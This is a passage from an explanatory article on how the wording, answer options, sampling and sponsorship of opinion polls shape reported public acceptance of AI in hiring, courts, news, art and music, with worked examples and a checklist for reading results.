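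It is less clear what role people thought the AI had. The abstract describes the automated condition both as decisions "supported by" AI and as decisions made by it, and that difference can change answers a good deal. The experiment measured trust, so it doesn't show how many Hungarians would accept either arrangement.

Orbán and Stefkovics report that the loss of trust was smaller among people who understood AI well, had few privacy concerns or had an open personality. The evidence for any one decision looks thin. In their regressions for one of the four decisions, a one-unit difference in understanding of AI went with 0.36 points more trust in the AI group and 0.20 points more in the human group, a gap of 0.16 with a margin of error of about 0.31. For openness the figures were 0.65 and 0.30, a gap of 0.35 with a margin of about 0.37. For privacy concerns they were −0.36 and −0.14, a gap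 of 0.22 with a margin of about 0.35. All three gaps are in the expected direction, but each could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger if the same pattern appears for the other decisions.

Questions that compare AI with "a human" still leave respondents to imagine which human. *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?* (Pethig and Kroenung, 2022) reports three studies, with 1,107 participants, on whether women turn to algorithms to avoid biased people. In the first, unemployed women choosing who would evaluate their chances of finding work were more likely to pick an algorithm over a man than over a woman. The second found the same in a hypothetical hiring process. The third suggested that this was because women saw the algorithm as more objective than a male evaluator.

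The algorithm was the same in those conditions, so a poll that found women more favourable than men to AI recruiters might be measuring what respondents expect from human recruiters. Pollsters can't separate those expectations from views of AI unless the question specifies the human recruiter. "A panel of three recruiters, at least one of them a woman" is clumsy, but it describes an alternative that an employer could offer.

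### Supplying an argument

In a 2021 study in *Science Communication*, Brewer, Wilson and their co-authors tested two opposing arguments about AI through an experiment in a nationally representative online survey in the United States. Some participants read a text that presented AI as a source of social progress, and others read one that presented it as a Pandora's box. Participants also saw a picture of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing AIs from films, or no picture at all. They then gave their views on developing, funding and banning AI.

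People who read the "social progress" text were more supportive than those who read the "Pandora's box" text. The pictures made no difference by themselves but changed the effect of the text. A stock photo of a robot in an online questionnaire could therefore affect the answers, depending on the words next to it.

Comparing the two texts measures the gap between the answers people give after an optimistic introduction and after a pessimistic one. It can't identify which text changed people's answers, since one of them could account for the whole gap. That requires a third group that reads neither text. A pollster needs the same kind of group to measure how far a preamble has shifted the answers in an ordinary poll.

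Supporting the development of AI is also very different from supporting an AI judge. The articles on catastrophic risks in Hou's experiment didn't change people's views on replacing workers, and Kramer's article on kidney exchanges hardly changed answers on other subjects. These results suggest that an argument mostly affects opinions on its own subject. If so, a general paragraph about the promise of AI at the start of a questionnaire is less likely to skew answers about AI judges than one sentence about AI judges just before that question.

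Arguments about human failings seem especially effective at changing people's answers. In research on allocating scarce resources, ordinary people preferred human decision-makers to AI, but the preference reversed when the researchers drew attention to possible human bias. Rewording a definition is likely to produce a much smaller change. A preamble saying that AI often beats humans is the same kind of argument, even if the pollster intends it as background.

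News can also work as an argument, though not always in AI's favour. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, surveyed 1,491 people from a nationally representative American panel and compared the effect of news about advances in AI with that of news about other scientific advances. People trusted the AI advances less, but the gap was smallest in medicine and largest in personal relationships. So an introduction that mentions "recent progress in AI" may help an AI doctor more than an AI matchmaker, which would exaggerate the difference between the two tasks.

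These experiments mostly give each person one side of the argument, though people usually hear several outside a survey. *Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2024) came closer to that by showing 1,035 Americans tweets about AI image generators. Some tweets presented the output as real art, some presented artists' concerns, some presented artists' outrage, and one version offered competing interpretations. Reading technology news and watching science fiction also predicted support. Respondents had already heard arguments elsewhere, so the tweets were not the only influence on their answers.

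Two opposing arguments don't necessarily cancel out. In experiments on political issues published in 2007, Dennis Chong and James Druckman found that when people heard both sides, the more persuasive argument tended to win, even if they heard the weaker one more often. A poll question with one sentence for AI judges and one against may therefore still favor one side. Only a pretest can show whether the sentences are equally persuasive, for instance by asking a separate group how convincing they find each one.

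The effect may also depend on whether people read about AI or use it. In Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger's *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (2026), participants in one German experiment read a news-style article and those in another talked to a chatbot. Both experiments contrasted messages about risk with messages about progress, and measured how people evaluated AI as a source of scientific information, which is closer to trust than to acceptance. The design would also suit acceptance questions, since a survey can now include a live conversation with the kind of system it asks about.

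### How long the effects last

Stoeckel's experiment, the Hungarian one and both of Brewer's each took place within a single survey, so none of them measured whether its effect lasted. An order effect probably fades fastest, because it depends on what the previous question brought to mind, and most people won't remember that question a day later. The effect of an argument might last longer, because people can remember a reason.

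Studies of other political issues have found different durations for framing effects. In an experiment on campaign finance that Druckman and Kjersten Nelson published in 2003, the effect of a one-sided article had disappeared after ten days. In a 2011 study of news framing, Sophie Lecheler and Claes de Vreese still detected effects after two weeks, mostly among people with a moderate knowledge of politics. The difference may come from the issue, the article or the participants. Neither result necessarily carries over to AI, where people now encounter new claims almost every day.

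A field experiment in the United States had a more suitable design. The researchers recruited more than 1,500 people on an online labour platform and randomly gave them either a human employer or an algorithm that hired them and assigned their work. The tasks contained positive information about AI, negative information or neither. The researchers surveyed the workers' attitudes in three waves, so they could see whether any change lasted. They found no evidence that having an algorithm as a boss affected support for AI in public policy. Since a period of paid work under an algorithm had no detectable effect, one sentence in a questionnaire seems unlikely to change people's views permanently.

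Any researcher can add a second interview to a split ballot, but this takes many participants. Suppose an argument raises acceptance of an AI recruiter by 10 points and half of that effect remains after two weeks. To have an 80% chance of detecting the remaining 5 points, researchers need about 1,570 people in each half at the second interview. If 70% of participants return, researchers need to start with about 4,500 in total.

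### Is a framed answer any less real?

Campaigners and some researchers reply that this framing is harmless, because public debate frames the issue too. They say people voting on AI judges would not have read just a neutral paragraph. They would have seen several years of media coverage since ChatGPT, and heard a minister promise shorter waiting times and a barrister describe a wrongful conviction. On this view, an answer given after an argument is as genuine as any other, and may better predict what will happen.

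The reply is right that no version of the question is free of influence. Even a bare question about an AI recruiter makes people think of something, and there is no reason to call the resulting opinion their true one. Organisations work hard to change what people think of. The FrameWorks Institute tested metaphors, values and ways of presenting the issue on 8,255 Americans. A pollster who wants to know what the public would say after a campaign like that has good reason to include its arguments in a survey.

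Unlike in a debate, everyone in a survey reads the argument, usually once, and answers within a minute or so with nobody there to disagree. In Druckman and Nelson's experiment, an article's effect disappeared when people discussed the issue with others who had read the opposite article, but not when everyone in the discussion had read the same one. Answers given after a one-sided preamble therefore predict what people would say if they heard only that side. People rarely hear only one side in a country with a free press, though they often do in group chats.

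The reply also doesn't help someone who wants to use the percentage. If acceptance of AI recruiters is 35% after one introduction and 50% after another, both figures may be real, but the headline "half the public would accept an AI recruiter" leaves out the introduction that produced the figure. A report should give both figures, with the wording used for each. The gap between them shows how much a campaign could hope to gain, at least for a short time.

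Some shifts are also more reasonable than others. Learning that human recruiters wrongly reject more applicants than the AI gives respondents a good reason to change their minds, whereas answering a question about human recruiters first teaches them nothing about the AI. A government could therefore gain support for a hiring system without testing it, by reminding people of bad recruiters, which is why Stoeckel's warning matters in practice.

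### Setting up the questionnaire

A survey that asks about both AI and human decision-makers should randomise which comes first. This doesn't reduce the sample size, since everyone still answers both questions. But randomising doesn't remove the order effect. If 30% accept the AI when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the pooled 35% averages two different situations. The survey's report should give the figure for each order and treat the answers to whichever question came first as the cleanest comparison, because those respondents hadn't yet been asked about the other decision-maker.

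Each respondent should also see the items in a long list in random order, because an AI that schedules hearings may seem more acceptable after one that sentences defendants than before it. But if earlier waves of a tracking poll used a fixed order, a new wave should keep that order or run the old and new orders side by side once, as with a change of wording.

The question should also name the human alternative, in as much detail as the real choice has. "Instead of a caseworker at your local office" is better than "instead of a human", and much better than naming no alternative. If no person would otherwise do the job, as with an advice line that is closed at night, the question should say so, because the comparison is then between an AI and nothing. The main question should not include arguments. A pollster who wants to test them can put them in separate versions, with one version that contains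 none.

Finally, the pollster should publish the whole questionnaire, including the introduction, any definition or picture, the questions on other subjects and their order. Readers often see only the question that produced the headline, which may look neutral even when the page before it was about corrupt politicians.

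## Answer options, samples and answers made up on the spot

Even a neutral question with nothing misleading before it can produce a misleading percentage, because the pollster also chooses which answers people can give, which answers to count, and where to recruit respondents.

### Counting the same answers differently

Suppose 1,000 people read "An AI decides who gets a job interview, and no person reviews the decision" and say how they feel about it. In this invented example, 80 are strongly in favour, 280 somewhat in favour, 240 neither for nor against, 180 somewhat against and 120 strongly against, while 100 don't know. The share in favour depends on what the pollster does next:

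| What the pollster does | In favour |
|---|---|
| Counts only "strongly in favour" | 8% |
| Adds "somewhat in favour" | 36% |
| Also drops the "don't know" answers | 40% |
| Also drops the neutral answers | 55% |
| Never offers those two options, and the undecided split evenly | 53% |

The first four figures come from the same answers. The last comes from a forced choice, the format IE University used, which offers no neutral or "don't know" answer. The AI gets a majority if more than 140 of the 340 undecided people (41%) choose it, but not if only a third do.

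Pollsters normally add "somewhat" and "strongly" answers together, but this combines enthusiasts with people who might accept the AI only if they could appeal its decisions. It can also hide which side has more people with strong views. In the example, supporters outnumber opponents by 360 to 300, but among people with strong views, opponents outnumber supporters by 120 to 80.

Leaving out uncertain or neutral answers can change a survey's result. In the OECD's 2024 question about AI in social programmes, excluding the 30% who were uncertain raises the share who thought it good for users from about 40% to 62%. Dreksler and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics, in which 28% of adults saw more risks than benefits in AI, 14% saw more benefits, and 43% thought the two were equal. Someone who left out that last group could report that two-thirds of people with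 a view were pessimistic.

Survey researchers disagree about whether to offer "don't know" as an answer. In experiments from the 1970s, Schuman and Presser found that offering it typically raised the share choosing it by around 20 points. Jon Krosnick and others have since argued that many of those people do have an opinion but choose "don't know" to avoid the effort of answering. In questions about AI decisions, offering the option is usually better, because the number of people without a view is worth knowing. Pollsters who suspect that respondents are avoiding the effort can ask the undecided which way they lean and report both figures.

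### Opinions that form during the interview

A non-attitude is an answer made up on the spot by someone with no settled view. Around 1980, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people about repealing a fictitious law, the "1975 Public Affairs Act", and about a third gave an opinion.

The American political scientist Philip Converse had found signs of the same thing in surveys that asked the same people identical questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many people switched sides between interviews on whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. If they had been gradually changing their minds, their 1956 answers should have predicted their 1958 answers better than their 1960 answers, but they predicted both about equally well. Converse concluded that a minority held firm opinions and the rest answered more or less at random.

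In the simplest version of this model, a share *s* of people hold a firm opinion and everyone else tosses a coin between yes and no. The share who give the same answer twice is then

*a* = *s* + (1 − *s*)/2, so *s* = 2*a* − 1.

If 70% of respondents repeat their answer about an AI judge a month later, only an estimated 40% hold a firm view. The estimate is too high if people remember their first answer, and too low if some of them changed their minds.

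John Zaller offered a less bleak account in 1992, arguing that most people carry around many half-formed reasons for and against something and answer by averaging whichever ones come to mind. Their answers then depend on what they have just heard or read, rather than being random, which would explain order effects such as the one Stoeckel found.

Both accounts probably applied to AI between 2020 and 2022. Hardly anyone had knowingly dealt with an AI judge or recruiter, so the reasons that came to mind may have come from films and headlines. In December 2022, Pew Research Center asked Americans to identify the use of AI in six everyday situations, and only 30% got all six right. Dreksler and colleagues found that many surveys assumed respondents were familiar with AI without measuring it.

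*Digital Technologies and Sampling* (2025), from the German social science institute GESIS, reports that in late 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, about 18% of the institute's 2,568 panel members did not know what ChatGPT was, and fewer than 48% had ever used it. More than two-thirds of the panel had joined through advertisements on Facebook or Instagram, so the share of all Germans who did not know what ChatGPT was was probably higher.

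The opposing view is that people can have a settled opinion about being judged by a technology they don't understand. Someone who has never heard of machine learning may be certain that only a person should send another person to prison. On this view, a poll about AI judges mostly measures values about human judgement, which are much older than the technology. Christopher Achen made a related objection to Converse in 1975, arguing that much of the apparent randomness in people's answers came from vague questions and not from a lack of real opinions.

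Lopsided results support the opposing view that many respondents have real leanings, because random answers pull every percentage towards 50%. For 90% to prefer an imperfect human boss to a flawless AI, at least 80% must have had some real leaning. But a leaning can be shallow. If everyone first thinks of a robot from a film, 90% may agree after only a few seconds' thought.

A better test is whether people keep their answers after learning more, and the results differ by role. Hou's participants read several pages about AI without changing their views on AI doctors and teachers, whereas Kramer's moved about half a point on a five-point scale after one article on kidney exchanges. Everyone has dealt with doctors and teachers, but few people had thought about who matches kidney donors. Made-up answers are therefore probably a mild problem in surveys about AI judges, doctors and teachers, and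 a serious one for benefits triage or visa processing, where few respondents know how humans do the job.

### Volunteers, yes-sayers and trick questions

In November 2024, Pew Research Center asked 11,114 American adults four trap questions in an opt-in survey. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports that 10% said they had visited the International Space Station and 6% said they used a social network that Pew had invented. 18% failed at least one question.

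Respondents who say yes to everything distort results most for the least popular uses of AI. Suppose they make up 10% of a sample, and 7% of the rest would accept an AI making final hiring decisions. The poll will show 16% acceptance, more than double the real figure. If real acceptance is 50%, the poll will show 55%. Such respondents also inflated the result of an Economist/YouGov poll that seemed to find one in five young Americans calling the Holocaust a myth. Pew found 3% with a more rigorous sample, according to Undark (2024).

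Careless respondents also favour whichever option appears first. Across 13 questions in Mercer's survey, an answer gained an average of 7 points when it was listed first. Among people who gave their age as 18 to 29, the average gain was 11 points. Bogus respondents often claim to be young, so they may account for some of the enthusiasm for AI that opt-in polls find among young adults.

Attention checks help if they are well chosen. Removing everyone who failed a trap question cut the average order effect from 7 points to 3. But the usual checks, such as removing people who finish very quickly, miss most bogus respondents, and trick questions can catch honest people who are confused. Removing bogus respondents can also expose another bias. Before screening, Mercer's sample had Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied in the 2024 election, which Trump won. Screening with trap questions put Harris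 3 points ahead, because bogus respondents who claimed to have voted for Trump had been masking a surplus of Harris voters. Similarly, an AI poll could remove respondents who say yes to everything and still have too many people who like computers.

There is some evidence that people recruited through Prolific are more favorable to AI than Americans in general. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) describes a Prolific sample that matched American adults on age, gender and party. In that sample, 29% were more excited than concerned about AI and 19% were more concerned than excited, compared with 10% and 52% in Pew's 2023 survey. The project was about chatbots, which may have attracted enthusiasts, so the gap may be smaller in other Prolific studies. But Eriksson, Mun and Hou all recruited there, and the levels of acceptance they found may be too high for the country as a whole.

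The German data show the same pattern, though less strongly. Regular ChatGPT use was twice as common among people who had joined through social media advertisements as among those from a probability sample. Averaged over all answer categories, the relative difference between the two groups was 37% for ChatGPT use but only 15% for attitudes to AI. Panels also differ from one another, and EMI, a company that sells survey samples, found that ChatGPT use ranged from 26% to 55% across its suppliers. Mentioning AI in the invitation may skew samples further. In *Hybrid Panels* (2026), people willing to join a survey panel that mixes humans with AI respondents had a more positive attitude to AI than people who were unwilling (3.63 against 3.13).

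Opt-in samples are more reliable for wording experiments than for percentages, but the results can still be off. In a 2026 conference talk, *Opt-in Online Research*, the pollster Gary Langer (not the Langer of the terminology experiments) cites research by Pape and Price. They found that question wording had less effect in probability panels, where people pay more attention. Most of the framing experiments on AI used opt-in respondents, so some of their effects may be smaller in the general public.

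### Small countries and translated scales

International polls often interview only a few hundred people per country. With 250 people, the margin of error is about 6 points for one country and 9 for the difference between two. Rankings are even less reliable, because if 17 countries had exactly the same opinion and a pollster interviewed 250 people in each, the top and bottom countries would still differ by about 11 points on average by chance. A country may therefore rank first in support for AI officials only because of sampling error.

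Translation affects the answer options as well as the question. German questionnaires often express "somewhat in favour" as *eher dafür*, which is closer to "more for than against". A hesitant person may find that easier to choose, which would raise the combined share in favour. Careful projects such as the European Social Survey have two people translate each question separately and then compare versions. Readers can't check a poll's translations if they aren't published.

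### When a chatbot fills in the form

Estimates of how many survey answers come from AI vary widely. The Prolific-funded study that Retraction Watch covered flagged under 1% at most companies. Langer's talk lists two other estimates from 2026. Sean Westwood and Samuel Frederick estimated 4.4% on Prolific, and Zhang and co-authors found evidence of bots in 6% to 19.6% of cases on most panels and 41% on one.

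Part of the disagreement is about which uses of AI to count. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) separates people who use a chatbot to help with an answer, AI agents that complete a survey when a person gives them the link, and agents that operate inside a panel with no human involved. It argues that Westwood showed only that the second use is possible, and that ordinary quality checks would have lowered the reported rates. One of the five researchers works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The distinction is still useful, because a person who asks a chatbot to polish a paragraph may answer the multiple-choice questions honestly.

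People who use a chatbot to answer a survey are a problem when the questions are about AI, because they are by definition AI users and probably fairly comfortable with it. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* found that AI-written answers were more uniform and more positive than those people wrote before ChatGPT. A researcher who asks why people object to an AI teacher could therefore get milder and more similar reasons than people really have.

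Probability panels are less exposed to bogus respondents, mainly because cheating on them earns so little. In Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?*, Courtney Kennedy calculates that someone running five bots on opt-in surveys could earn $30,000 a month, compared with about $22 for a member of Pew's panel. Kennedy also accepts that opt-in polls can come close to probability polls when they measure what all adults think about a familiar matter, such as the president's performance. The use of AI to decide on parole is a much less familiar subject.

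### A robot to make your decisions

Oracle, which sells databases and business software, announced in April 2023 that 64% of people and 70% of business leaders would prefer their difficulties with data "to just go away and to have a robot make their decisions". The headline was *70% of Business Leaders Would Prefer a Robot to Make Their Decisions* (2023).

That combines two wishes, so someone who is tired of spreadsheets but would never obey a robot has no good way to answer. The press release doesn't give the question or the answer options, so the 64% may include people who only somewhat agreed. It also reports that 74% of people make ten times as many decisions a day as three years earlier, which is hard to believe and suggests many respondents were agreeing with whatever they read.

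The 14,250 respondents were employees and business leaders in 17 countries, and they answered through mobile apps and websites in January 2023. The pollster did not weight the results. Fortune (2023) called the poll a survey of more than 14,000 business leaders, leaving out the employees.

Two other polls on AI and decisions look very different:

| | Oracle | Pew Research Center | SurveyMonkey |
|---|---|---|---|
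| Date | January 2023 | December 2022 | February–March 2026 |
| Respondents | 14,250 employees and leaders, 17 countries | 11,004 US adults | 8,482 US adults |
| Recruitment | Apps and websites | Probability panel | Opt-in panel |
| Question | Would like difficulties to go away and a robot to decide | AI making final hiring decisions | Whose input they prefer for an important decision |
| For AI | 64% | 7% | 4% |
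| Against AI, or for people | Not given | 71% | 66% |

These figures don't measure the effect of sponsorship, since the questions, countries and samples all differ. Handing over your own tedious decisions is also more attractive than letting an employer's software judge you. The SurveyMonkey (2026) poll had a sponsor with the opposite interest. SurveyMonkey sells surveys of real people, and it found that Americans prefer real people's opinions to AI-generated ones. Respondents could also say that they trusted both equally (17%) or neither (13%), answers that Oracle's headline doesn't allow for.

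Oracle has a clear commercial interest in the survey, and one of its brochures uses the figures to sell cloud software, alongside claims such as that decision makers need a way to automate more decisions. Its earlier polls had similar results. In 2018, 93% of 1,320 human resources leaders and employees said they would trust orders from a robot, according to The Register's *Oracle, for one, says we'll welcome our new robot overlords* (2018). Oracle's *Money and Machines* (2021) reported that 67% would trust robots more than humans to manage finance, and concluded that it was time to embrace AI for the job. A company can get such results without falsifying anything, by choosing the topic, the wording of the statements and the headline.

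### A checklist for any published result

1. Find the exact question, and not the headline's version of it. Check whether it asks two things at once, whether it names the person the AI would replace, and who has the final say. Without the wording, nobody can tell what the percentage is a percentage of.
2. List every answer option with its share. Put the neutral and "don't know" answers back into the total, and separate "strongly" from "somewhat". If the pollster offered no way to be undecided, treat anything between about 40% and 60% as a divided or unformed opinion.
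3. Find out how people got into the sample and how many belong to the group in the headline. The American Association for Public Opinion Research, the profession's main body in the United States, says that giving a margin of sampling error for an opt-in poll is misleading. Its task force, in Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026), *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, also wants pollsters to disclose how many respondents were human and which tasks they gave to AI.
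4. Look for the dates of the interviews, which can be months before publication. Oracle's respondents answered about two months after ChatGPT appeared, and the results came out in April.
5. Ask who paid and what they sell. Then look for a poll on the same decision from a sponsor with a different interest, or none. If only the first sponsor's polls find a majority, rely on the others until someone repeats its question with an independent sample.

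## Asking about creative work

People can choose not to listen to an AI's song, but a loan applicant has to live with an AI's refusal. Someone may be happy for companies to sell AI songs without wanting to hear one, and may still enjoy one in a café without knowing that an AI made it. Accepting that AI makes something, wanting the result and being able to tell it from a person's work are three different things. The question "Are you in favour of AI music?" doesn't separate the first two or cover the third.

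Quality is also harder to describe for creative work. A survey question can include an AI recruiter's error rate, but a painting doesn't have one, and many people value a painting partly for who made it. Telling respondents that an AI paints "as well as a human artist" won't reassure someone who cares mainly that a human made the painting.

### News made mostly by AI or mostly by people

The best repeated questions are about news. The Reuters Institute, a centre for the study of journalism at the University of Oxford, has asked about it every year since 2024. For the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), the polling company YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people online in each of six countries: Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents said how comfortable they were with news made in four ways:

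| How the news is made | Very or somewhat comfortable |
|---|---|
| Entirely by AI | 12% |
| Mostly by AI, with some human oversight | 21% |
| Mostly by a human, with some help from AI | 43% |
| Entirely by a human journalist | 62% |

The two middle versions are 22 points apart, although both could describe the same article. If a reporter supplies notes, an AI drafts the text, and the reporter corrects it, the publisher could call that AI with human oversight or a human with AI help. The wordings differ both in who does most of the work and in whether the second party "oversees" or "helps". A split ballot that varied these separately would show which matters more.

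In the last row, 38% did not say they were comfortable even with news made entirely by a human, so some of the discomfort in the first row is with news in general. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026* found that only 37% of people across 48 countries and territories trusted most news most of the time. A newspaper that reports "only 12% comfortable with AI news" should also report that 62% were comfortable with news made entirely by a human.

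Adding human oversight raised comfort by 9 points, which is less than one might expect from the hiring and medical studies. One reason may be that sceptical respondents don't believe the phrase "with some human oversight". Only 33% thought journalists always or often check an AI's output before publishing it, ranging from 57% of those who strongly trust the news to 19% of those who strongly distrust it.

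Comfort also depends on the task, and people seem to mind AI most where they would see or hear it. In the same survey, 55% were comfortable with AI correcting spelling and grammar, 53% with translation and 41% with writing headlines. The share fell to 30% for rewriting an article for different audiences, 26% for creating a realistic image when no photograph exists, and 19% for an artificial presenter or author.

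The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) added Australia, Finland and Norway to its survey. It found that 12% of respondents were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, unchanged since 2024 according to Coats (2026) in *Audiences Still Want Humans Behind the News, Reuters Finds*. With some human oversight, the figure was 19%, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*. This is no real change from 21%, since the Institute does not consider differences of two points or less meaningful.

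Weekly use of AI tools in the six original countries rose from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025 and 51% in 2026 (Simon 2026, *AI is becoming an information gateway*). So far, people have taken up the technology without becoming more favorable to news made by it, so neither trend is a good proxy for the other.

Comfort with human-made news may even be rising, from 58% in 2024 to 62% in 2025 and 67% in 2026. The last figure comes from an unofficial summary, fg-zettelkasten's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), which misdates the report to 2012, so it is worth checking the original before quoting it. The averages also aren't strictly comparable, because the survey grew from six countries to nine. Two of the added countries are Nordic, and Denmark, which was already included, had one of the widest gaps between comfort with AI news and comfort with human news.

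The Institute's larger *Digital News Report* uses only the two mixed versions, and coverage of it often quotes the other end of the scale. The broadcasting trade show IBC reported that 52% of Americans and 63% of Britons were uncomfortable with news produced mostly by AI in 2024. A year later, the University of Technology Sydney's *Putting the AI cart before the news horse* (2025) reported that 18% of people worldwide were comfortable with it, as were 21% of Australians, up from 17%. The comfortable and uncomfortable shares don't add up to 100% because both leave out the people in the middle.

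In August 2024, Pew Research Center asked Americans how well AI would write a news story compared with a journalist. Of those surveyed, 41% thought it would do worse, 19% better and 20% about the same. Roughly four in ten therefore expected AI to be at least as good, far more than the 12% in the Reuters surveys who were comfortable with news made entirely by AI. The countries and samples differ, but it looks as though many people who think AI could write the news still don't want it to.

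Pew's respondents were more pessimistic about the effect on society. Half expected AI to have a negative effect on the news Americans get over the next 20 years, and 10% expected a positive one. A pollster could fairly report any of these results as "what the public thinks of AI in journalism".

### A video made with AI

IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025) surveyed 3,010 adults in ten European countries in October 2025. It asked whether, if they "knew an informational video was made with AI", they would trust its information "more, less or the same than one made only by humans". Of all respondents, 59.9% said less, 34.8% the same and 5.3% more.

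Distrust was highest in France (75.3%) and Spain (71.4%). Even in Romania and Italy, where it was lowest, people who would trust it less slightly outnumbered those who would trust it the same. With only about 300 people per country, the order of countries with similar results means little.

In this question, "made with AI" covers everything from automatic subtitles to a wholly invented presenter, while the alternative, a video made "only" by humans, rules out even the subtitles. The question also asks people to predict their own reaction to a label, which they may do badly. And it is about information, so someone who distrusts an AI video about vaccines could still enjoy an AI cartoon.

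In the same survey, 85.5% wanted clear labels in apps, videos and ads when AI had created a voice or image. The two answers are consistent, since people who would rate a video lower for being AI-made need a label to identify it.

### Pictures and music before and after 2022

Few polls asked about AI art before 2022, probably because few people had seen any. Image generators such as DALL-E 2 and Midjourney opened to the public that year. Pew asked about them in December 2022, in the same survey as its questions on hiring. Among people who had heard of AI that makes images from a written description, about three in ten called it a major advance for the visual arts. Among those who had heard of AI that writes news articles, about one in six called it a major advance for the news media. These results exclude people who hadn't heard of the technology, and respondents could call it an advance without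 wanting it.

Most earlier evidence comes from experiments. In 2019 Joo-Wha Hong and Nathaniel Ming Curran showed 288 people six artworks, some by AI and some by people, and varied what they said about the artist. Being told that an AI had made a work generally didn't change how people rated its artistic value, except among those who already believed that AI cannot make art. A year later, in a larger experiment with 565 people, Martin Ragot and colleagues found that participants rated paintings lower when they believed an AI had made them.

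The pattern was similar for automated journalism, which then mostly meant software filling in templates for sports results and company earnings. In 2020, Andreas Graefe and Nina Bohlken combined 12 studies with 4,473 participants. Readers found automated and human-written articles equally credible but the human-written ones much more readable. When researchers varied only the stated author, readers gave higher ratings to articles they believed a person had written.

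The most detailed recent poll on music is an Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in eight countries that the streaming service Deezer commissioned in October 2025. Two-thirds of streaming users said they would listen to fully AI-generated music at least once out of curiosity, 40% said they would skip it if they came across it, and 80% of respondents wanted clear labels. A headline writer could use either of the first two figures, but they are compatible because someone can be willing to try AI music once and still usually skip it.

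### The same picture with a different label

A label experiment shows people identical works and varies only who they think made them. In *Humans versus AI* (2023), Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues showed participants paintings that were all made by an AI, but randomly labelled each one "human-created" or "AI-created". Participants liked the paintings more, and rated them as more beautiful, profound and valuable, when they were labelled human-created.

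A second study repeated the result and looked for reasons. The label's effect on liking and beauty depended on how much of a story people saw in a painting and how much effort they thought had gone into it. For profundity and worth, people who were more positive about AI showed less bias.

Each participant saw both labels, one after another, which makes it easy to guess what the researchers want to know. It also encourages participants to compare the pictures, which someone looking at only one couldn't do. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Blaine Horton and colleagues, 2023) studied that comparison in six experiments with nearly 3,000 participants. People valued art less when it was labelled as AI-made, even when they said they couldn't tell it from human work or believed a person had collaborated on it. Human-labelled pictures also seemed more creative when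 people saw them beside AI-labelled ones.

Later work has mostly confirmed the bias, though it is often small. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments on creative writing with about 27,000 participants and found that disclosing that an AI had written a piece lowered its ratings by about 6% on average. They tried various ways of removing the penalty, but it persisted. Alwin de Rooij's 2025 meta-analysis of research on visual art also found that people judge a work less favourably on average if they think AI was involved.

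In music, the effect of an AI label depends on the genre. Daniel Shank and colleagues (2023) told listeners that either an AI or a person had composed electronic pieces, and the label made no difference to how much they liked the music. With classical pieces, listeners liked the music less if they thought an AI had composed it. Perhaps people partly expect electronic music to come from a machine. If a survey asks about "AI music" without naming a genre, respondents have to choose one themselves, and their answers may depend on which one they choose.

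For news, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) tested headlines on nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people think it less accurate and less worth sharing, whether it was true or false and whether a person or AI had written it. Labelling a headline false had about three times the effect. In a second experiment, they varied the explanation of the AI label, and people who saw no explanation assumed that AI had done all the work. So many people probably take "made with AI" in a questionnaire to mean "made entirely by AI", which also affects how to read the IE University result.

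### A penalty for AI or a bonus for people

If people rate work lower when it is labeled as made by AI than when it is labeled as made by a person, the AI label may have lowered the rating or the human label may have raised it. As with Brewer's optimistic and pessimistic texts, telling these effects apart takes a third group, which here sees the work with no label.

Yunhao Zhang and Renée Gosline (2023) tested how knowing the source affects people's ratings of advertisements and campaign messages written by professionals, by ChatGPT or by both together. Readers who didn't know the source rated the AI's work higher. Ratings rose when readers learned that a person had written the text, but didn't change when they learned that an AI had been involved. Zhang and Gosline called this human favouritism rather than AI aversion.

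That seems to conflict with Horton's finding that people devalue AI art. Part of the explanation may be that people don't expect an advertisement to be a form of personal expression. The unlabelled group also isn't a fully neutral baseline, because people who see no label make their own guess about who made the work.

Suppose people would rate a picture *H* if they knew a person had made it and *A* if they knew an AI had. Without a label, they think there is a probability *p* that it is AI, and their rating falls between the two in proportion:

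unlabelled rating = *p* × *A* + (1 − *p*) × *H*

Suppose people give a picture a rating of *H* when it is labelled human-made and *A* when it is labelled AI-made. Suppose also that they rate an unlabelled picture (1 − *p*) × *H* + *p* × *A*, where *p* is the probability they give that it is AI-made. The AI penalty is the unlabelled rating minus *A*, or (1 − *p*) × (*H* − *A*). The human bonus is *H* minus the unlabelled rating, or *p* × (*H* − *A*). If *H* is 5 and *A* is 4 on a seven-point scale, a *p* of 10% gives a penalty of 0.9 and a bonus of 0.1. A *p* of 80% gives a penalty of 0.2 and a bonus of 0.8, even though people's attitude to AI is the same.

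This simplified account can't explain everything in Horton's results, where the comparison itself raised people's opinion of the human work. But it suggests that whether studies find a penalty for AI work or a bonus for human work will change as AI work spreads. In 2025, only about 15% of the Reuters Institute's respondents said they often or always came across news stories they suspected were unlabelled AI work. If such suspicion becomes normal, a "human-made" label should raise people's opinion of a work more, and an "AI-made" label should lower it less, even if nobody likes AI work more than before.

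In studies of art and fiction so far, the AI label seems to lower ratings, and placing human work next to AI work raises ratings of the human work. For advertising copy, the best experiment found only the increase for human work. To find out which applies to book covers, for example, a researcher should use three groups and ask the unlabelled group who they think made the cover. Each group needs about 390 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, so the experiment would need nearly 1,200 people.

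### When people can't tell

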